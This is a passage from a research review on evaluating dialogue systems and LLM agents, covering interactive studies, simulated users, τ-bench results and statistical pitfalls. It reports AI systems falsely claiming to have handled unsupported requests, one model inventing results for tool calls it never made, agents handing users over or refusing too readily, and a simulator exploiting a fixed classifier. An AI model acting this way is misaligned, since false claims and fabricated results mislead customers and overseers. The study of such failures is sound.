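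Across the four systems, the correlation with human success was −0.46 for corpus success, 0.76 for the critic and 0.99 for the agenda-based simulator. Lubis and colleagues describe the critic's agreement as strong. But with only four systems, the usual 95% interval around 0.76 runs from about −0.75 to 0.99, which is too wide to show whether the true correlation is even positive. The simulator's interval starts at about 0.6. AuGPT's human success is so far above the others' that any measure that ranks it first will appear to agree well with human success.

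*Towards Automatic Evaluation of Dialog Systems* (2021), an earlier attempt to estimate live ratings from logged dialogues, criticised a study of seven chatbots on the same grounds and used 24 agents in one experiment and 29 in another. Testing the critic on that many booking systems would show whether it can replace a simulator. Until then, its main advantage is that a team with a new corpus can train a critic without first building a simulated user.

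## 2023: users who do not know what the system can do

A simulated user can react to any reply, but its goal still limits what it asks for. Cheng and colleagues gave their simulator the goals written for the MultiWOZ workers, which contain only requests that the system supports. A person or program given such goals behaves like a user who already knows the system's limits. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) named this problem user familiarity bias in *Revealing User Familiarity Bias in Task-Oriented Dialogue via Interactive Evaluation*. An interactive test that reuses corpus goals therefore has the same bias as the corpus.

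An unsupported request is different from a search that finds nothing, such as the one for an Australasian restaurant. If a tourist asks whether a restaurant allows dogs, the system cannot correctly say yes or no because the database has no field for the answer. Real customers ask such questions because they have not seen the list of slots.

### Ninety-nine conversations with one system

Kim and colleagues recruited 20 people at a technology company and randomly assigned ten to each of two groups. Both groups talked to GALAXY, a 109-million-parameter end-to-end model that the team had trained on MultiWOZ 2.1. One group received restaurant and hotel goals from the corpus, while the other received part of such a goal plus up to two realistic requests that the system did not support.

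The team found these requests by asking InstructGPT, a language model from OpenAI, to complete descriptions of a trip to the UK. They discarded unsuitable suggestions and sorted the rest into a list that included gluten-free food, wheelchair access, cancellation policies and whether pets were welcome. Participants saw their goals as structured lists rather than full sentences, so that they would not copy the wording.

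Each participant held five conversations, one of which was lost to a technical problem. Participants were to repeat any request the system misunderstood, up to twice. Afterwards, they reported whether they had reached the end and whether anything had gone wrong. One researcher then labelled the errors in every dialogue.

| | Corpus goals | Goals with unsupported requests |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogues | 50 | 49 |
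| Ended without trouble | 24 | 4 |
| Mean severity (0 to 2) | 0.68 | 1.39 |
| Turns with a false claim to have handled a request | 2.4% | 23.6% |
| Turns with an irrelevant reply | 14.6% | 23.4% |
| Turns with a self-contradiction | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Turns with needless repetition | 4.8% | 6.6% |
| Turns with poor fluency | 4.8% | 3.7% |
| Turns with another error | 2.9% | 2.7% |

A severity of 0 means the dialogue ended without trouble, 1 means the participant finished despite some trouble, and 2 means the participant gave up. The averages imply that participants gave up on about 8 dialogues with corpus goals and about 23 with unsupported requests. The difference in severity remained significant (p = 0.002) when the analysis allowed for differences between participants.

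Both groups used the same system, with the same policy and wording, so this experiment isolates one kind of user shift, a change in what users ask for.

The largest increase was in what Kim and colleagues call "pretending", where the system claims to have handled a request that it cannot handle, or answers a question that it cannot check. One participant asked whether the restaurant Wagamama was pet-friendly, and the system said that it was and offered to book a table. Given the average dialogue lengths, the rates correspond to about 11 false claims in the first group and 122, or 2.5 per dialogue, in the second.

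Participants complained about repetition and irrelevant answers, and one was unsure whether a booking had gone through. They did not report these false claims as a problem, because a confident "yes" about pets looks like good service. Some of the dialogues that ended "without trouble" may therefore contain false claims. Checking the answers against the database, as the organisers of the ninth Dialog System Technology Challenge did, would not reveal these claims, because the database has no information about pets.

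Participants also showed no sign of improving over their five conversations, although a study of 20 people could easily miss a modest improvement. Users have little chance to learn a system's limits when it responds yes to requests it doesn't support.

### GALAXY's score on the corpus

*GALAXY* (2021), which introduced the model, reports a success rate of 86.2% on MultiWOZ 2.1. *Mars* (2022) gives the model's MultiWOZ leaderboard figure as 75.7%, computed with Nekvinda and Dušek's standard scoring script. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2024) lists both results side by side.

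The corpus score of 75.7% and the 48% of corpus-goal dialogues that ended without trouble measure different things, so the 28-point gap between them does not show how much worse the system did with live users. A dialogue can count as a success on the corpus even if the system repeats itself or writes clumsily, whereas participants could report both as trouble. Counting every dialogue that participants finished gives a live figure of about 84%, which is higher than the corpus score. Neither live figure is equivalent to the corpus score, because nobody checked whether the venues met the participants' goals.

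The copy of GALAXY may also have differed. Kim and colleagues trained theirs from the public code, and *TOD-Flow* (2023) reports that its team could not reproduce the official predictions from that code. Kim and colleagues give no corpus score for their copy. Comparing the two groups of participants is sounder because both used the same copy. Still, users in the first group had some trouble in about half of the conversations, even when they asked only for supported things.

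### Missing information and the failure to admit it

The results for the second group combine two failures. GALAXY had no information about pets, and supplying it would have required a new database field or another source, not more training on the same goals. Even a system that always answered truthfully would have left some participants without what they wanted if it used this database, so the experiment's design caused part of the difference in severity.

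The second failure is that the system did not tell the user it had no information about pets. It could have said so and offered the restaurant's phone number. Training on dialogues with MultiWOZ-style goals does little to teach a model such a reply, because users in the corpus ask about things the clerk can look up. False claims are therefore better evidence of a fault in the system than abandoned dialogues.

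Kim and colleagues also tried GPT-4-turbo, a large language model since replaced by newer ones, on one example of each main type of error. The model first chose from GALAXY's list of dialogue acts and then wrote a reply. It did better than GALAXY on most of the examples. When the user asked about a hotel's cancellation policy, it said it had no information. But when the user asked whether Wagamama was pet-friendly, it said the restaurant did not allow pets, which was as unfounded as GALAXY's "yes".

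The researchers present another reply as an improvement in fluency, but it says that the model has cancelled a reservation. The set-up they describe has no step that could cancel one, so this too looks like a false claim. The trial has only one example per error type, which is too few to estimate how often the model would make such claims.

The researchers concluded that preventing false claims depends heavily on system design as well as on the model. The system's list of dialogue acts included inform, recommend and no-offer, but no act for saying that a request was outside the service. They recommended detecting such requests and showing users the system's intermediate results so they can see what it has understood. A user who could see that the search contained no condition about pets would have a reason to doubt the "yes".

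Later work with tool-using agents supports the point about design. In *ReIn*, Kim, Nam and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku in simulated airline and retail conversations that began with a problematic request. If the request was unsupported, the agent was supposed to hand the user over to a human, but without extra help it did so only about 20% of the time. An agent that honestly declined and carried on also failed this test, so the other 80% of cases did not necessarily involve false claims.

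If the request was ambiguous, the agent had to file an internal report and then complete the task, and it almost never succeeded without help. *ReIn* suggests that the difference arose because the agent's standing instructions mentioned handing over to a human but not filing a report. Success rose substantially when a separate module detected the problem and inserted into the agent's reasoning a recovery plan that used a developer-defined tool. When the plan only told the agent to begin with an apology and used no tool, the success rate was 0%.

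### Unsupported requests can spoil supported ones

*Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (Shim, Song and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to separating the two failures. It added three unsupported requests to each simulated user's goal but left the original tasks achievable. A program then checked whether the final database contained exactly the changes that the original goal required, so an agent could get full marks by declining the extra requests and completing the rest.

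All five language models tested did worse, on both MultiWOZ tasks and τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. On MultiWOZ, GPT-4.1-mini fell from 92.7% to 89.3% and Qwen3-235B from 77.8% to 62.4%. Some declines, such as Qwen3-30B's from 48.3% to 47.2%, were small enough to be noise. Missing abilities cannot directly explain the larger declines, because the score depended only on tasks the agents could do. Several models kept fetching the same tool documentation, which used up their limited steps. Qwen3-235B more often invented results for database calls it had never made.

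This score measures damage to the supported tasks but leaves out false claims that don't change the database. If an agent tells the user that it has reserved a window seat when the booking tool has no seat option, the database still looks right and the dialogue counts as a success. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) examines such claims more directly by asking workplace agents unanswerable questions and treating invented details as errors.

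Training with difficult simulated users can reduce the damage. Shim and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on successful MultiWOZ dialogues with cooperative simulated users. It then completed 91.6% of tasks with such users but only 61.2% when they added unsupported requests. Adding difficult users to the training data raised these figures to 93.5% and 85.7%. The same simulator supplied the training and test users, so the gain with people could be smaller. The model got better at completing a task despite requests it could not meet, but it gained no new booking abilities.

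An agent can also give up too easily. Shim and colleagues left out eight τ-bench tasks in which the right answer was to hand the user over to a human, because agents facing difficult users did this too often. An agent that always refuses or hands over would score well on a test where those are the only correct responses.

### How far the 2023 result extends

The study's rate of false claims does not show how often customers would meet them, because the researchers decided how many unsupported requests to include, and one misunderstood request could produce several errors if a participant repeated it. The labels also depend largely on one person's judgement. All the researchers worked out the error categories on about ten dialogues, but only one of them labelled the full set, and that person would have been able to tell from the requests which group a participant was in.

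The study had few participants, all from the same company. Of these, 60% had a master's degree or doctorate, and only three were native speakers of English, the language of the test. Kim and colleagues argue that their findings extend to any model trained on similarly constructed data, but they tested one model in two domains. A language model drafted the unsupported requests, and the researchers did not compare them with real travellers' requests. These weaknesses alone are unlikely to explain a tenfold difference in false claims, but how much the difference matters in practice depends on how often real customers make unsupported requests.

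### Participants and people with a real need

Study participants also have different reasons from customers for talking to the system. The participants in the second group were not really planning to take a dog to dinner, so a false answer had no consequences for them.

Ai, Raux and colleagues (2007) measured such differences in *Comparing Spoken Dialog Corpora Collected with Recruited Subjects versus Real Users*. They studied Let's Go, a telephone service for Pittsburgh bus passengers that later supplied calls for the first tracking challenge. They paid 39 people from the University of Pittsburgh to complete three tasks each in a laboratory, and compared 102 of the resulting dialogues with 200 calls that the public made to the same version of the system over four days.

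The system completed 80.7% of participants' tasks and 67% of real callers' tasks. A task counted as completed if the system gathered enough information to search and then reported a result, even if it had misunderstood the caller. Participants stayed on the line longer and said more per turn, which Ai and colleagues interpret as greater patience. Real callers interrupted, asked for help and used the telephone keypad more often. Background noise alone made up 20% of their opening turns, compared with 2% for participants.

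Real callers were also more familiar with the buses. Many opened with a route number because they already knew their bus and only wanted the time, while participants often began with a place from their assigned task. A customer may know the subject well but not know how to use the system, and giving participants a written goal doesn't reproduce either condition. The overall mix of dialogue acts was similar in the two groups, so Ai and colleagues suggest that data from either group could train a simulator that works at the level of dialogue acts. They warn that data from participants may not be enough for simulating interruptions and wording.

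These differences can change which system looks best. In 2010, speech researchers followed assigned scenarios in calls to several systems built for the same bus service. Three of the systems then took calls from the public. *Spoken Dialog Challenge 2010*, by Black, Burger and colleagues, reports the share of calls that gave a correct result.

| System | Researchers with assigned tasks | Real callers |
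|---|---|---|
| SYS1 | 64.9% | 60.3% |
| SYS3 | 89.4% | 64.6% |
| SYS4 | 74.6% | 71.9% |

SYS3 fell 25 points and lost first place, while the other two falls are within the margin of error. Black and colleagues attribute much of SYS3's fall to speech recognition, where the word error rate rose from 27.9% to 42.5%. SYS4 asked for one item at a time, which probably kept callers' answers easier to recognise. The researchers who called in may have needed less of this guidance.

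The same calls show roughly how often real people ask for something a service cannot provide. In 7% to 12% of the live calls, depending on the system, the system correctly told the caller that the route was not covered or that no suitable bus was running. In another 11% to 18%, it gave that answer wrongly. Because these systems were wrong more often than right when they turned callers away, admitting a limit is useful only if the system has first understood the request.

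For a later challenge on open-ended conversation, described in *Interactive Evaluation of Dialog Track at DSTC9*, Mehri, Feng and colleagues (2022) recruited unpaid volunteers through Facebook advertisements and let them talk to 11 systems on a website called DialPort. They spent $2,500 on advertising and collected 4,651 conversations, excluding offensive ones, at about 54 cents each. Of these, 2,960 had at least four turns, the minimum for evaluation.

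Mehri and colleagues argue that paid users may do the minimum needed to get paid, while real users hold longer conversations. They cite the bus study for the problems with paid users, but in that study the paid participants held the longer dialogues. The two settings differ too much for either result to be a general rule. A bus passenger wants to hang up as soon as they know the time, while a volunteer chatting online can continue for as long as the conversation is interesting.

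DialPort used volunteers, which removed the effect of payment. But unlike a booking system's customers, they had no booking to make. A test of unsupported requests would ideally use people planning a real trip, let them ask their own questions, and check the answers with the hotel or restaurant afterwards.

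## 2024 to 2026: language models as simulated users, compared with people

Finding people with a real need and checking afterwards what they got takes time and money. Since 2024, the main benchmarks for customer-service systems have instead used a general language model prompted to play the customer. Developers also no longer need to train the system itself on a corpus such as MultiWOZ. They can give a general language model a written company policy and tools, such as a database search and a booking function. Researchers usually call such a system an agent.

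### How τ-bench works

Shunyu Yao and colleagues released τ-bench in 2024, with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In one retail task, the customer wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If no clicky keyboard has the right size and lighting, the customer will exchange only the thermostat. A language model receives these instructions and plays the customer in a chat with the agent.

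*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) describes two checks that the agent has to pass. The final database must match the single correct outcome, and the agent's messages must contain any facts the customer needed. A program looks for these facts by matching text. The successor, τ²-bench, adds telecom tasks in which the simulated customer also has tools and can, for example, turn off airplane mode on a phone.

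This design removes much of the mismatch that recorded corpora cause. The agent continues from its own replies, so policy shift and wording shift disappear as long as the developer deploys the tested version. Memorised restaurant names also matter less, but models released after a benchmark may have seen its tasks in training. Seshadri and colleagues therefore chose GPT-4o as their agent, because it is older than the benchmark.

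User shift remains because the designers choose what the simulated customers ask for, and a language model determines how they ask, when they reveal a detail and how they react to the agent's mistakes.

### Recent scores

Agents now complete nearly all the telecom tasks. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* page lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3% and GPT-5.4 at 98.9%. On τ-bench's retail tasks, AnotherWrapper's *tau-bench Retail* page listed Claude Opus 4.6 first, at 91.9%, in August 2026. On τ²-bench's airline tasks, Claude Fable 5 led with 80.2% on 22 October, according to OpenRouter's *tau2 bench airline* page. A newer banking domain is much harder. GPT-5.5 scored only 41% to 46% there in *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026).

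Faulty tasks may lower some airline scores. Princeton's *Benchmark* page on the original τ-bench reports problems in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and contradictions with the airline's policy.

The choice of simulator matters even more. In Jain and Sandhu's tests, GPT-5.5 completed 92% of the airline tasks with one simulated customer and 64% with another. A leaderboard score therefore depends on both the model being tested and the model playing the user. Steel.dev, which tracks such scores, notes beside some of them that GPT-5.2 played the user.

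### Changing only the simulated customer

Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent and ran all the retail tasks three times with each of four simulators. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the simulator to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Jain and Sandhu did the same with GPT-5.5 as the agent, seven simulators and 375 tasks in four domains. They also had Claude Opus 4.8 check whether each simulator had followed its instructions.

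| Simulated customer | Agent's success | Simulator followed every instruction | Simulator's cost per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.6% | 86.4% | 5.6 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.4% | 77.8% | 18.4 cents |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 77.9% | 61.2% | 2.5 cents |
| Gemma-31B | 73.7% | 84.5% | 1.8 cents |
| Gemma-26B | 72.0% | 75.9% | 1.5 cents |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 72.0% | 75.2% | 0.6 cents |
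| GPT-5.4-mini | 64.4% | 59.9% | 1.4 cents |

Each simulator attempted each task once, so chance could produce a spread of up to about six points. The actual spread is 15.

The simulators' most common fault was giving information before the agent asked for it, which their instructions forbid. One opened a telecom call with its name and phone number. This fault lowered the agent's success by only 4 points on average, and raised it in many comparisons. But in successful conversations, the agent made about one fewer tool call when the simulator had volunteered information, so it did less of the work the task was meant to require. Simulators dropped or changed their goal much less often, but when they did, the agent's success fell by 52 points.

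The language model's check of whether simulators followed instructions misses some failures. Telecom simulators must carry out some actions on the phone, which a program can verify. The program found 54 conversations with a required action missing, 23 of which had passed all of the language model's checks.

### 451 people in the customer's place

These comparisons show that simulators differ from each other, but not which of them resembles a person. For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customer in all 165 τ-bench tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent and three conversations per task. They then ran the same tasks and agent with 31 simulators, and compared the simulators with the people on four aspects of behaviour.

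| Aspect | One thing it counts | People | A simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | messages of three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Information pattern | identifiers, such as order numbers, per message | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8B) |
| Clarification | messages that express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o) |
| Error reaction | messages that change approach | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |

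GPT-4o was also polite in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% of people's messages. When the agent asked one participant for a name and postcode, he typed only those. GPT-4o answered the same question in full sentences and apologised for not remembering the order number.

For each count, if the simulator's value is $M$ and the human value is $H$, the score is

$$100\times\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H},$$

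which is 100 when the two are equal. For politeness, GPT-4o gets about 48. The average within each aspect gives four scores, $D_1$ to $D_4$. The composite index adds two more:

$$\text{USI}=\tfrac16\big(D_1+D_2+D_3+D_4+100(1-\text{ECE})+\text{Eval}\big).$$

ECE, the calibration error, is the gap between the agent's success with the simulator and with people, measured at each level of task difficulty and then averaged. Eval measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's.

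The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Comparing separate groups of human participants with each other gave a score of 92.7. More capable models were not reliably better simulators. For example, Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, while the much weaker Claude 3 Haiku scored 61.8.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8%, and lower with the four models that developers had fine-tuned to behave like users or people. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the models failing to follow the task instructions. They conclude that ordinary simulators create an "easy mode" by revealing everything at once, tolerating mistakes and never getting frustrated.

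The first of those reasons may be the weakest, since Jain and Sandhu found that early disclosure hardly affected a strong agent's success. People also make mistakes that a language model doesn't. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with a simulator, and attributed 62% of the failures with people to the user, compared with 40% of those with the simulator. Some of the human errors may come from the study, because a participant can overlook part of a written instruction, while a customer is less likely to forget which item they wanted to return.

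The index also doesn't show whether a simulator that behaves like people produces the same results as they do. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only 61.9, yet its calibration error was 0.086, close to the 0.081 between groups of people. DeepSeek-V3.1, which had the highest score, had an error of 0.119. A developer who only wants to predict success rates might do better with the less human-like simulator.

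Zhou and colleagues tried to fix the behaviour by prompting GPT-5-mini to reveal details gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people. The calibration error also rose, from 0.18 to 0.29, and the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

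### The database check and the customer's verdict

After each conversation, participants said whether the agent had completed their task. They reported success in 70.6% of the conversations that failed τ-bench's automatic check, and failure or only partial success in 33% of those that passed. Participants were therefore about as likely to report success after a failed check as after a passed one, and their judgments matched the check in only about 53% of conversations.

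The check is still useful because it can catch errors that participants miss. If an agent sends a refund to the wrong card, the customer may be satisfied until the bank statement arrives. Participants could see traces of the agent's tool calls, but they had no answer key. Some of the disagreement in the other direction may come from correct refusals. When participants said that company policy had prevented the task, the agent had passed the check 81% of the time.

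But the check also makes errors. It accepts only one final database, even if the customer would have been happy with another, and the study's 165 tasks include the airline set, which has 24 known problems. The participants' ratings and the check seem to measure different things, and a developer needs both. A language model's ratings cannot replace the participants', at least in the case Zhou and colleagues examined most closely. GPT-5.1 overrated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the scale.

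### Eighteen tasks and four countries

Seshadri and colleagues also replaced the simulator with people, but used GPT-4o as the agent and only 18 retail tasks. To choose them, they ran every retail task five times with a simulated customer, grouped the tasks by number of successes, from zero to five, and took three from each of the six groups. This makes the set harder than the full benchmark, so its success rates can't be compared with those above.

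The agent succeeded in 45.2% of its conversations with participants from the United States, compared with 50.0% with the simulator on the same tasks. Its success rate was 50.6% for White participants who mostly used Standard American English and 39.4% for Black participants who mostly used African American Vernacular English. This difference remained significant after the team adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. It was largest among people over 55, where the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the group of Black participants over 55 had only 22 people.

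The agent took the right action with the wrong details more often in conversations with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.0%, compared with 25.2%). The study doesn't show whether this happened because the agent misunderstood their wording or because the groups differed in some other way. A simulator that uses only one style of English can't reveal such a gap. Among people aged 18 to 34, success rates in India, Kenya and Nigeria ranged from 43.5% to 46.2%, and the differences between countries were not significant.

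### Are simulators too easy, or too hard?

On the three tasks that the agent never completed with the simulator, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with American participants. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulation understates success on the hardest tasks. This seems to conflict with the finding that simulators are too easy.

Much of the conflict may come from how the tasks were sorted. The five runs used to sort them also supplied the simulated score. At the hardest level that score is zero by definition, so the score with people could only match or exceed it. But failing five times in a row doesn't make a task impossible, since an agent with a true success rate of 20% will fail all five runs about a third of the time. Tasks chosen for extreme results tend to produce less extreme results later, which statisticians call regression to the mean.

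The size of the effect depends on how true success rates vary between tasks. If every rate from 0 to 1 is equally common, a task with $k$ successes in five runs has an expected true rate of

$$\frac{k+1}{7}.$$

For $k=0$ that is 14%, so a perfect copy of a human customer would seem to understate success on the hardest tasks by 14 points. The retail tasks are easier on average than this assumes. If the number of tasks at each success rate is proportional to that rate, the average is 67% and the figure rises to 25%. If most tasks almost always succeed or almost always fail, it drops to around 11%. Regression to the mean could therefore explain between a third and four fifths of the 30.8%.

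The same team reran the test after telling the simulator to be less polite, and 11 of the 18 tasks changed level. The team interprets this as sensitivity to the prompt. But if the tasks' true rates are evenly spread, chance alone would move about 11 of the 18, even with an identical prompt.

The same problem affects their overall calibration error, which was 15.1 points for American participants. Even a perfect simulator would score about 8.6 points under the even-spread assumption. The team could remove the effect by sorting the tasks with one set of runs and scoring the simulator with another.

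Regression can't explain all of the results. For tasks where the agent succeeded in three of five simulated runs, the formula gives an expected success rate of 57% with people, but the actual rate was 39.0%. This supports the view that simulators make some moderately hard tasks too easy, although there were only three tasks in this group, so one unusual task could have a large effect.

Zhou and colleagues sorted tasks by average success across all 31 simulators, so luck in a few runs mattered far less. Their evidence on overall difficulty is stronger, and it suggests that most prompted simulators are too easy. It is still uncertain whether they are also too hard on the most difficult tasks.

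### Why use simulators at all?

Simulators allow experiments that would be too expensive to run with people. The study of 31 simulators used about 15,000 simulated conversations and 495 with people. With Gemma-31B as the customer, the user's side of all 375 tasks in Jain and Sandhu's benchmark costs less than $7. Most teams would never test for a fall from 80% to 75% between two versions without a simulator, because detecting it takes roughly 2,200 conversations. At the same rate, simulating the user in those conversations would cost around $40.

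A developer can also test every version of an agent with the same simulated customer and goal, repeating the test after each change. A person who has already completed a task is no longer new to it. Human participants also vary from one round of testing to the next, and this variation can hide a small improvement or be mistaken for one.

A simulated user can reveal a fault without being typical of real customers. If an agent breaks company policy or cancels the wrong order for a polite customer who explains everything clearly, the fault is real, however few customers write that way. In the 45 failed conversations with the simulator and the 45 with people, the agent alone was at fault in 49% and 24.5% respectively. Seshadri and colleagues present this difference as a distortion, which it is for anyone estimating success with real customers. But for a developer looking for bugs, a failed simulation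 is about twice as likely to reveal one as a failed conversation with a person.

A success rate that is too high may not matter either when a team only wants to know which of two agents is better, provided the simulator raises both agents' rates equally. Neither human study could test this, because each used only one agent in its human conversations. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing many agents with simulators first, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain to see whether the ranking holds.

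### Making simulators more human

Language models prompted to act as users stay on task but don't write like people, while models fine-tuned on users' messages sound natural but drift from the task. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) trained a model to do both by fine-tuning it on real users' chatbot messages and then applying reinforcement learning. The reward was partly for conveying the whole task and partly for fooling a classifier trained to tell real users from simulated ones. They retrained the classifier every 25 steps because a simulator trained against a fixed one soon learned to exploit its weaknesses.

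A conversation counted as valid if it conveyed at least 80% of the task, ended properly, avoided basic errors such as switching roles, and was classified as human by at least one of three classifiers. The new simulator, UserLM-2.0, produced valid conversations 46.2% of the time, compared with 14.1% for the best simulator already released and 6.7% for GPT-5.6-Sol prompted to play a user. Among real conversations, 80.2% were valid.

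The improvement was mainly in staying on task. A classifier trained specifically to spot this simulator and a more general one both scored its conversations as less human after reinforcement learning than before. Only a commercial AI detector scored them as more human. The simulator also did worse on detailed requests. The share of its conversations that were valid fell from 91% when it had one piece of information to convey to 24% when it had six. The hotel part of the sample MultiWOZ goal alone has six pieces of information. UserLM-2.0 was trained on chatbot conversations without any tools or bookings, so its performance as an airline customer is unknown.

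A small model trained on real customer-service data can simulate customers quite convincingly. In *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several small models on about 88,000 technical support chats from a telecommunications company. Sixteen volunteers then compared pairs of conversations without knowing which were real. The team calculated realism ratings from 333 votes. The best model scored 1103 and real conversations scored 1111, a difference well within chance. GPT-4o-mini, which was not fine-tuned on the chats, came last with 845.

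A classifier could still tell the best model's conversations from real ones with 97.7% accuracy. Veyret and colleagues suggest that each conversation can seem plausible even though the whole collection is unlike real traffic. The classifier may also have picked up on the support worker's messages, because the model played both the worker and the customer. Its accuracy was 77.9% on single customer messages within real conversations. The team didn't use the simulators to test an agent.

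A simulated user can sound human and still give an unrealistic estimate of an agent's success rate. *CUEing User Simulators* reused 483 of the human conversations that Zhou and colleagues had collected, in which the agent's success rate was 61%. When GPT-5.4 Mini played the customer, PPol, a method that generates detailed personas, produced the conversations that a language-model judge found hardest to tell from human ones. But the agent's success rate with PPol differed from the human figure by 22 percentage points, compared with 9 for the plain simulator with no persona. The paper's own method, which turns records of how people behaved into written instructions for the simulator, also left a gap of 9 points. Its gap was smaller than the plain simulator's when Gemini played the customer (12 points against 21) and larger when Llama did (35 against 21).

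### Can the metrics detect a broken simulator?

A team choosing between user simulators needs metrics that give defective simulators lower scores. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether existing metrics do this. They introduced ten defects, for example by telling simulated users to approve broken work, favour one agent, pursue a different goal or stop too early. They then checked whether the metrics scored these conversations lower than normal ones.

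Of three sets of metrics from earlier studies, two detected six of the ten defects and one detected five. The behavioural part of the index from the 451-person study detected none. It missed even users who put all their requirements into the opening messages, although one of its components measures that. Averaging over many components perhaps diluted the change. No earlier set detected favouritism towards one agent, which is particularly harmful in a test meant to rank agents. Some scores went up when the simulated user accepted broken work.

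The team's own set of metrics detected all ten defects. But they designed the set in response to the gaps they had found, and they counted a defect as detected if any one metric fell, so defects planted by someone else would be a fairer test. The conversations were about building things such as web apps and games, and the metrics may behave differently in customer service.

They then compared six simulators using 351 sessions with real users. One simulator best reproduced users' behaviour and goals, but a different one came closest to the ranking of agents based on real users' reactions.
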